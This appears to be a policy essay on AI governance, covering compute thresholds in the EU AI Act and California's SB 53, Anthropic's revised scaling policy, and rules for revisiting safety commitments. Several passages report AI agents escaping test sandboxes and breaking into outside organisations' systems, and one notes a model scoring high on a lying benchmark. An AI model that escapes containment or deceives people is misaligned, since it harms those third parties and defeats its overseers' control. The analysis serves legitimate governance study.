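A developer's board can change its own threshold at a meeting, but once lawmakers write one into a statute, only a legislature or an authorised regulator can change it. By then, companies and other governments may rely on it. Lawmakers have most often based these thresholds on training compute, the total number of simple calculations (such as additions and multiplications) that a developer's chips carry out to train a model.

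### Why lawmakers counted operations

Lawmakers wanted to identify models that might be dangerous before anyone released them. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, but a developer can work out its training compute from the plan for the training run. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second will together pass 10^25 operations after about 29 days. The company that rents out the chips can roughly check this figure, whereas a claim about what a model can do is much harder to check.

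Compute serves as a proxy for how dangerous a model is. Models trained with more compute have usually been more capable, and more capable models can usually do more harm, but neither relationship is exact.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

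The European Union settled on a threshold of 10^25 training operations in December 2023. Article 51 of its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that threshold has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce severe risks. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the EU's threshold covered the leading model of the day, while the American threshold was higher than any known model had reached.

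California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, adopted the American figure of 10^26 operations in September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the law applies to anyone who trains a model using more than that amount of computation, but puts most duties on developers that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's legislature had passed its RAISE Act that June with a different second test, a training cost above $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law, including the revenue test. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

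### How far the line has moved

Better algorithms let developers train more capable models each year with the same number of operations. If developers need *g* times less compute each year for the same result, an ability that once took *T* operations takes *T*/*g*^*t* after *t* years. If *g* is 3, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 takes 10^25/27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, in 2026. The European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, so by 2026 some of the smallest general-purpose models under the AI Act could have that ability.

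A threefold yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is close to the best-known published estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that this compute halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

| Time for the compute needed to halve | Yearly gain, *g* | What 10^25 falls to in three years | What 10^26 falls to |
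|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 6.8 × 10^22 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

That estimate only covers progress up to 2023, and progress has sped up since. METR's November assessment put the recent pace at Anthropic at roughly double the earlier one. In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year, doubling the pace means 81-fold growth. If compute still only triples, algorithms must supply the other factor of 27. A *g* of 27 would bring 10^25 down to 3.7 × 10^23 in one year instead of three. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace gives a *g* from about 6 to 240, so 27 is very rough. The calculation also assumes that every gain in ability came from cheaper training, and some surely came from elsewhere.

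Drift is probably slower among the models a threshold is likely to miss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the past gain came from methods that help most at large scale, and that small models had improved far more slowly than people assumed. A developer working well below the threshold also lacks the leading companies' unpublished methods. For such a developer, 3 is probably a better guess than 27.

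The count leaves out the compute used when people run a model. Take a model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 operations. A team of agents that produces a billion tokens while working on one problem uses a million times as many. The agents may well solve problems that a single answer could not, yet the model's legal status is the same in both cases.

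SB 53 counts the compute that goes into fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so its total includes part of what it takes to make a model reason well. It leaves out the compute the model later uses to reason about each answer. This omission hardly mattered in 2023, when chatbots gave quick, short answers. It started to matter in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model designed to reason at length before answering.

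### Ordinary models over the line

As developers spend more on training, a fixed threshold also comes to cover ordinary models. If a company's training compute triples every year, a model series that began at a tenth of the threshold crosses it in just over two years. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations by June 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

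They also tried a moving threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year, and that number would change little over time.

Whether the number should go up or down depends on what the law is for. Someone who cares about a particular danger, such as help with a biological weapon, should want it lowered, because training a model to the same ability takes less and less computation. Lawmakers who want to cover only the few leading developers would have to raise it. A model trained with 10^25 operations in 2026 is ordinary for that year, but it is more capable than GPT-4 was, and whatever danger people saw in GPT-4's abilities remains even though more companies can now match them.

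The AI Act gives reasons both to raise its threshold and to lower it. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which points to a higher number as those models improve. But Article 51 also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason for an update, which points to a lower one. California's choice is clearer. State officials must review the definition of a frontier model so that it covers models "at the frontier" of development, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The legislature recognised that this excludes some models that could become dangerous. AGORA's *California SB 53* includes its finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need new legislation.

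### A first filter or a poor proxy

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends compute thresholds as a first filter. It argues that no other measure is so closely related to ability and also easy to calculate, available early and open to outside checks. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they would use it only to decide which models a regulator looks at more closely, and then use evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs. They also expect regulators to update the number and add other measures over time.

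Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. Small models often outperformed older ones many times their size. Developers could improve a model after training while adding little to its count of operations, and nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale. If governments used thresholds at all, she wanted them to update the thresholds as the field changed and combine them with other measures of risk.

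Both sides thought a fixed number used alone would go out of date, but they disagree about whether a flawed filter is worth having in the meantime. The answer depends on what happens to the models it sorts wrongly. Including a harmless model places little burden on its developer if the only requirement is to publish a report, but missing a dangerous one is serious unless there is another way to catch it. In the EU, *Article 51* (AI Act Service Desk) also lets the Commission designate a model on other grounds, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. SB 53 provides neither correction, so a model below 10^26 operations is outside the law however capable it is.

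Governor Gavin Newsom made an argument much like Hooker's in September 2024, when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. A rough threshold is easier to accept in SB 53 because less depends on it. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care, whereas SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Developers that meet only the compute test have to publish a high-level transparency report, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

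Hooker's case against training compute as the measure has grown stronger since 2024. Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training thresholds lose much of their point if more of a system's ability comes from compute at the time of use. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in the same year that governments regulate companies according to their spending on AI research instead of trying to sort individual models. California's revenue test moves partway toward that. It spares a small firm that rents enough chips to pass 10^26, but it would also spare a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still lists which companies such laws should cover among the choices California has to make.

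Heim and Koessler's case has held up better in practice than in theory. The companies whose agents broke into real systems in 2026 are among the largest developers, and a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 easily covers them. So far the drift has mattered mainly for developers behind the frontier, and there is much less public evidence about what their models can do.

### Ways to change the number

| Rule | Route for changing the number | Use so far |
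|---|---|---|
| US executive order | The Commerce Department could set new conditions | None before the president revoked the order |
| EU AI Act | The Commission adopts a delegated act | None by 27 July 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | State officials give yearly advice and the legislature decides | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | New legislation | Lawmakers changed the tests before the duties took effect |

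A delegated act is a rule that the Commission writes under a power that EU lawmakers have given it. It takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission judges when that is. The official text of 27 July 2026 still has the 10^25 threshold.

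California considered a similar power and did not adopt it. In 2024 a State Assembly committee proposed letting a state agency update the definition of a covered model in SB 1047 from 2027. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend updates. SB 53 was introduced in January 2025 and took effect a year later. If the legislature acted on the department's first report at the same pace, a new number would apply from January 2028. At a *g* of 3, the compute needed for a given ability would fall by two-thirds between the report and the change, compared with about a quarter in the three months a delegated act takes to clear.

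Yet lawmakers have used legislation, the slow route, more than the quick one. New York changed its tests by legislation within months. In the EU, the Council and Parliament amended the AI Act itself in May 2026, about six months after the Commission proposed it, and left the compute figure of 10^25 unchanged. A difficult procedure therefore doesn't explain why that figure is still in force.

The Commission may think the number still works, since it covers every leading developer and the power to designate covers the rest. It may also be avoiding an argument over whether to raise or lower it. Raising the number would release some companies from their duties just as agents were breaking into other firms' systems, while lowering it would put those duties on many smaller developers, including European ones. Neither reason would be entrenchment. It would be entrenchment if the Commission kept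 the number because companies have built their compliance work around 10^25, but outsiders couldn't tell from its silence which reason applied.

Lock-in is more likely in California because of what SB 53 tells reviewers to consider. They should prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law applies to them. Compute meets all three conditions, but a test of dangerous ability fails the last because no one can run it on an untrained model. Reviewers must also take account of thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and match a federal definition where it serves the law's purposes. Each of these instructions is sensible, but together they favour keeping 10^26. As more states copy that threshold, the first state to change it would lose more consistency with the others.

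California's next changes may come from the governor's recommendations rather than the annual review. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out recommendations on 18 November for independent testing during training, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. It also calls for baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, that would make a compute threshold irrelevant to those standards, though a bill would still have to define an AI company. The recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models got out of test environments, and came six weeks before the first scheduled advice on the definitions was due.

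### Standards that arrived late

Laws often leave the technical detail to standards bodies, where companies and experts negotiate it. The EU treats a company that follows an official harmonised standard as complying with the matching part of the AI Act. *AI Act*, an implementation timeline from European Parliament Research, records long delays in writing these standards. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026, 41 months after the request, they published one standard, on quality management, and were still writing the others.

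Lawmakers then postponed the rules for high-risk systems in the 2026 amendments, partly because the standards were not ready. The last of those rules will now apply from August 2028. A company that had prepared for the original date could reasonably feel that preparing early had put it at a disadvantage.

By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers instead to a code of practice, which is quicker to write and revise but does not carry the same legal presumption. The lack of standards may have been lucky, because standards begun in 2023 would have described how to test a chatbot, and a company following them in 2026 could have claimed the presumption for methods that no longer fitted its models. Singer and colleagues describe this as a general dilemma for governments, which may entrench policies that don't work if they act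 early or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait.

### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

The AI Act's treatment of research may prove a bigger problem than its compute figure. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021 and based it on EU product-safety law, in which most duties begin when a company puts a product on the market. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) notes that South Korea and Vietnam also regulate AI as a product. That approach works if a model can do little harm before its release. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests, and Google reported a similar case in September.

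The Commission's AI Office gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. The Office is asking developers, among other things, whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission says only that it is assessing the replies.

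Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these tests. The main reason it might not is Article 2(8). As quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, it excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". On a plain reading, a laboratory test of an unreleased model is exempt, regardless of what the model does.

The same article denies the exemption to testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition badly. Although Hugging Face's servers were real, OpenAI and Anthropic meant their agents to stay inside the simulation. Still, it would be odd if a company that tested openly in the real world had duties while one whose agents escaped by accident had none.

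The exemption may also have ended before the tests began. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that a developer can put a system into service by using it in its own business, after which the Act applies. The Commission's guidelines lend some support, since they treat a model as on the market if the developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product for others, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes that a model OpenAI used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. Pistillo's argument is fairly strong if staff had used that model to build products available in Europe, but much weaker for a newly trained model that had been used only in tests.

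A second exemption, in Article 2(6), covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly. EU chemicals law also separates scientific research from research aimed at products, and defines the former as small-scale work "under controlled conditions". By that standard, the exemption no longer covers an agent that has left its sandbox and is on another company's servers. But a court could instead use the definition in EU data-protection law, which suits the companies better because it includes technological development and privately funded work.

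The Commission told Soares (2026), for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of advanced models must manage severe risks from the start of the main training run until they retire the model. It has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about an escape in May, which would make little sense if the Act wholly exempted tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus and that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raised "complex interpretive questions".

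Even if the Commission won the argument over scope, it would have trouble using its strongest power, which is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. It can't recall a model that was never on the market, and Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin notes that a company can also say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. A fine would still hurt the companies, and Stanciuc reports that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. But the known break-ins by both companies' agents happened before 2 August, when the AI Office could not yet impose fines, so the companies may contest a fine as well.

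SB 53, which California passed more than a year after the EU adopted its AI Act, explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. By then the danger was easier to see. The AI Act's lifecycle duties partly address it, and nobody has yet passed up a chance to close the gap because doing so was too hard. But if EU judges eventually read the exemption broadly, the Commission could not fix it with a delegated act, because it can use those acts to change the thresholds in Article 51 but not the law's scope in Article 2. Only Parliament and the Council can amend the scope.

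## Does making a safety rule easier to revise make it easier to weaken?

A law that only Parliament and the Council can amend may keep its mistakes for years, but the companies it covers can't rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Voluntary safety frameworks are easier both to correct and to weaken. Anthropic's board, for example, can fix a bad threshold or drop a good one at a single meeting.

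### Why sensible people break sensible promises

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the underlying difficulty in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never build dams there, and if people believed it, they would build elsewhere. But once houses stand on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build there anyway and the government builds the dams. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because it is best in advance but not when the time comes to carry it out.

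A company can be tempted in the same way to break a promise to pause AI development. Suppose it promises to stop training if a model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. The promise is worth 6 points immediately, because it attracts careful staff and gets them working on safeguards early. There is an even chance that the company will later have to stop, which would gain 8 points by preventing harm but lose 10 in other ways. When the company makes the promise, the expected value is 6 + ½ × (8 − 10) = 5. By the time it has to stop, it already has the 6 points and stopping would mean a net loss of 2, so it is tempted to continue training. If the staff had expected this, the promise would not have attracted them.

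Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers do better to follow rules than to decide afresh each time. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that anyone could see a breach, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested, for example, a two-year wait before a new rule took effect.

The policymakers in that argument know what their actions will do, whereas Anthropic in 2023 was guessing. If stopping turned out to prevent only 1 point of harm, keeping the promise would mean a net loss of 9 points. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company dropped a promise because it became burdensome or because the company learned it was a mistake, and both may be true.

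### Karnofsky's case for dropping the promise

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models, or to hold back their release, if its safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the implied promise to do this even if other developers did not. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea of these policies, joined Anthropic in January 2025, began pressing for the change the next month, and led the rewrite. He gave his reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post that drew a long argument in the comments.

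Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He thinks none of this needed an ironclad promise, because a company would be embarrassed to miss a safety standard it had set for itself.

Karnofsky thinks such standards work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as a runner gets a better time by chasing a personal record than a world record. His main success story is the filters against weapons-related requests. Building them required help from many departments with other priorities, and the public goal made that help easier to get. But the next level of security would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers once its models crossed certain thresholds, which its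 leaders thought might well happen within two years. He saw no way to do this in time except to stop development, possibly for years, or to restrict the models so severely that the effect would be similar. The staff could try long shots or make gradual improvements, and neither had the urgency of the earlier work.

The unreachable target also made honest risk assessment harder. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, it would have to stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

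Karnofsky had also come to doubt that a pause would alarm anyone. The original plan assumed that tests would show when models had become dangerous, early enough to act on and clearly enough to convince governments. Instead, after the biology tests, Anthropic could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and he thinks a company that paused during it would appear to be raising a false alarm, while its competitors would find it easier to recruit and raise money.

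He had always seen the first policy as a rough version that people would improve, and it frustrated him that many treated it as a "sacred cow" and any loosening as dishonourable. If he had expected that, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy at the start. He thinks it should be hard for a company to drop a good policy for a bad reason, but that this shouldn't make every revision hard.

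### What the critics thought Anthropic had promised

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. He quoted a 2023 exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called the conditions for a pause "very clear" and accused a doubter of not having read the document. Habryka argued that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed to anything.

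Hubinger answered that he had been defending the clarity of the text and had never said it would stay the same. That is a fair account of what he said, but the doubter wanted to know when Anthropic would actually pause, and a clear text doesn't settle that if the company can change it. Anthropic has disputed that its policy is so easy to change. A spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* said the board must approve changes, and Karnofsky notes that his own revision took about a year of hard work. So changing the policy was slow, but nearly everyone who had to agree to it was inside the company.

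Another commenter had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the if-then structure, and wrote that people had made career decisions based on that structure. Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change dramatically. He was also surprised by how few critics could say who had promised what, and to whom. Habryka's conversations are evidence about specific promises, but apart from the exchange with Hubinger, readers mostly have to rely on his memory of them.

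Karnofsky and Habryka agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka had been telling Anthropic's staff for years that no company could keep out state-backed hackers without drastic measures, and that Anthropic would have to rewrite the requirement before it applied. He says they dismissed this. He thinks the promise did harm while it lasted, because some people planned on the assumption that Anthropic could prevent a foreign government from stealing its models. The failure can be both a reason to make more modest promises, as Karnofsky concludes, and a reason to distrust whatever the company promises next, as Habryka does.

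Habryka also doubts that filters have been a success. He guessed that about ten hours of effort would get past the safeguards on nearly any model, which would barely slow down someone serious about building a weapon, though he admitted that he had spent only around five hours thinking about it. A single method that gets past the safeguards on every question is much harder to find, and the UK's AI Security Institute needed months to produce one.

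Other commenters thought Karnofsky was treating the political climate as something Anthropic couldn't influence. They argued that if competition was forcing the company to drop safety promises, its leaders should be saying so as loudly as possible. One complained that the debate had avoided the subject of the fortune those leaders stood to make. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* now says that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and calls for federal requirements on frontier developers.

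### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new risk reports. But they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they lost less from the change than people who had counted on a pause.

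Anthropic's defenders also point out that the old promise had an escape clause. In the first version, from 2023, the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from late 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic also pressed the US government to act. The promise was therefore nearly unconditional in 2023, as critics remember, but had become conditional by late 2024, as defenders say.

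Until 2026, Anthropic's policy started from strong future safeguards, which the company could weaken if competitors did not match them. The new policy starts from weaker safeguards, which the company strengthens if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could lead to the same result, but the burden of persuasion has shifted from the company, which used to have to justify doing less, to anyone who wants it to do more.

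Williams and Freund considered three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the last, because the escape clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals or board approval before it released especially capable models.

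Keeping the old wording would not have guaranteed much either, because a company that interprets its own rules can get around them without revising them, however hard they are to change. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. OpenAI similarly decided that a requirement for extra safeguards did not cover GPT-5.3-Codex, and called its own wording ambiguous.

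### What Anthropic held back in November

Anthropic's chief executive announced several kinds of restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, and some news reports conflated them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the six weeks apply to training and that the pause on releases is separate.

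| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve, with no date given | The filters fell short of what more capable models need |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining, the first stage of training, of the next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights better and improve alignment |
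| Use of a new frontier model in research on its successors | 14 days after training | To try out a limit on AI improving itself |

Amodei called these steps "voluntary and unilateral" and said that Anthropic hoped to formalise them over time. Anthropic took them ahead of a law that he wants Congress to pass, so no existing rule seems to have forced them. The release pause comes closest to the old if-then form, because the company waited when models became more capable and the safeguards were not good enough. But the company itself also decided which safeguards were good enough. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the training delay was not prompted by a security incident or any credible concern about one.

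This gives Karnofsky's side some support. Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to do so, and it delayed training for longer than the two weeks that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning in August under a written rule. There is also some support for his argument about distorted assessments, because Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated AI research only after that threshold had stopped requiring security against state-backed hackers, which made meeting it easier to admit. But METR's review and the coming share sale also gave the company reasons to be open, so the new policy may not deserve the credit.

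The critics can answer that six weeks is a small part of the delay the old promise might have required. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model's time horizon grows about 1.3-fold in six weeks and tenfold in a year, and Karnofsky thought the old security requirement might have meant stopping for years. Amodei argues that the delay is "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right, but a company willing to delay for six weeks could still refuse to delay for a year. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for the law.

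Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Rumours of an AI breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the weekend, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay. Still, it counts against the idea that any unilateral slowdown must ruin a company's business.

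On balance, the episode is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a moderate sacrifice for safety, but weak evidence that their policy made them do it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can't predict which it will do, and that is the weakness of relying on judgement. Amodei says the company will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but outsiders can't check whether it is satisfied the way they could check a test score. A different chief executive, or the same one with a competitor two months ahead, might be satisfied sooner.

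### Rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen

Gallagher complains that current laws put no barrier to a company weakening its commitments. One possible barrier is an asymmetric rule, under which a company could tighten a safeguard immediately but would have to publish its reasons, obtain an outside review and wait, perhaps for 90 days, before loosening one. This suits the problem that Kydland and Prescott described, because a company close to a release is tempted mainly to loosen safeguards.

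Anthropic has a mild version of this. It says it will try not to make the goals in its safety roadmap less ambitious just because it can't meet them. OpenAI must explain important changes to its governance framework whether they strengthen or weaken it.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude more insiders from the threats it covered, eight days before the standard took effect. With a 90-day wait, that change could not have applied until August, so Anthropic would have had to propose it in February, meet the broader standard or delay Claude Opus 4. The February 2026 rewrite would have taken effect in late May, and Habryka and the others would have objected before the decision was final. Their objections might not have changed the decision, since Anthropic had already debated the matter internally for a year.

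Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how many proposed loosenings are mistakes. Suppose a company proposes ten, delaying a justified one does 3 points of harm, and adopting an unjustified one does 20. If outside review stops half of the unjustified ones, it prevents an average of 10 points of harm per unjustified proposal. With three unjustified proposals, review prevents 30 points of harm and the delays cause 21. With two, review prevents 20 and the delays cause 24. Anthropic's revisions include both corrections and retreats, so review might well have prevented more harm than it caused, but the balance would shift against review if reviewers also blocked good changes.

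Making every safety rule slow to loosen can also make people less safe. Forced password changes were a strict rule that encouraged predictable passwords, and a procedure that made rules harder to loosen than to tighten would have kept that rule in place even longer. Kydland and Prescott's exception for emergencies would help in urgent cases, but NASA's repeated waivers before the *Challenger* accident show how an exception can become routine.

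Someone must also decide which changes count as loosening. It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's revised threshold for novel weapons does, or its move from fixed tests to a reasoned case. If the company classifies its own changes, it can describe a loosening as a clarification. If it sends every doubtful change to outsiders, minor corrections will have to wait for review too.

The largest drawback of making safety rules hard to revise may come before anyone proposes a revision, because a company that expects its promises to be hard to withdraw has a reason to make fewer of them, as Karnofsky says he would have done. Gallagher gives an example from California, where SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to comply with it and left its more detailed policy voluntary.

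A company could avoid some of this by applying the slow procedure only to safeguards it already runs, such as its filters. It would know that these were achievable and what they required, so it would have less reason to promise little. But this narrower rule would not have delayed the change to the insider standard or the end of the promise to pause, because both concerned protections that Anthropic had not yet put into effect.

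## How can a safety practice be designed to be revisited?

A waiting period for loosening a rule only matters once someone proposes a change, and many outdated rules last because nobody does. AISI, for example, kept an open internet connection for stronger and stronger models because nobody was required to reconsider it at a set date, test score or event. Researchers who study regulation call the remedy planned adaptation, in which a government commits in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and arranges for someone to gather new evidence in time for the review.

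### Five programmes out of 32

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that did both. They first found eleven candidates in reports that agencies wrote in 1992, when President George H. W. Bush gave them 90 days to review all their rules. Lawyers and officials suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide schemes brought the total to 32.

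The researchers then checked whether each review had taken place and had changed anything of substance. More than half of the candidates failed this check. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any had been kept. Other agencies changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered it and left the rules as they were. The highway safety agency published studies of how its rules had worked, but its staff knew of no rule that had changed as a result.

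Five programmes remained, covering air pollution, aviation safety, medicines, human nutrition and animal nutrition. The search was informal, and missing records don't prove that a review never happened. McCray and colleagues also didn't measure whether the five programmes kept their rules more up to date than other agencies did. Still, the count suggests that setting a review date is easier than following through on it.

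In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from the people who decided whether to change the rule, a feature an AI developer could copy. Pressure for the best-known programmes came from outside the agencies, which worried about looking indecisive and had little money for reopening old questions. Interest has since spread to newer technologies, and IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) records a 2016 conference on using the approach for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

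### Air quality every five years

The fullest example is the US Environmental Protection Agency's limits on six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress required the agency to review each limit every five years. Agency scientists summarise the research on a pollutant, and a committee of outside specialists checks the summary. Policy officials wait for that check before advising the head of the agency on whether to change the limit.

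The agency has repeatedly missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. But by 2010 it had completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some limits and relaxing others. The reviews also changed what the agency measured. Its early rules targeted visible smoke, but as studies linked smaller particles to more harm, it moved to particles smaller than 10 micrometres and then to those smaller than 2.5. Congress paid for much of this research, including a ten-year programme timed to inform the reviews.

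Nobody knows how quickly the agency would have made these changes without the deadlines. But a missed deadline did not end the process, because outsiders could sue to force the agency to start. Nobody had a similar power over OpenAI when its promised annual review came due in April 2026 and no new framework appeared. A five-year cycle would also be far too slow for AI, because at the current pace the time horizon would double nearly seventeen times in that period.

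### Fixed review dates

Anthropic makes its review dates harder to skip by tying them to a public document. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must rate the danger from the company's models, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose important cases in which staff departed from the safeguards described in the previous report. The August report disclosed the eleven months of contractor chats without bioweapon filters. Anthropic had already found that gap without the report, but outsiders might not otherwise have heard of it.

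The first two reports came out in February and August 2026, close to the six-month limit. The August report covered the company's models up to 15 July, so the last full assessment could be seven months old when the next one is due in February 2027. At the current pace, time horizons grow almost fourfold in seven months. The extra analysis that Anthropic must do for a much more capable model covers part of this gap.

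Reports like these take a lot of specialist time, and Anthropic's experience with three-month testing suggests that a tighter schedule could crowd out better work. They can also become a ritual in which staff record doubts and then reach the same verdict as before. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points in the August report without changing its conclusions. But Anthropic did raise its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in that report.

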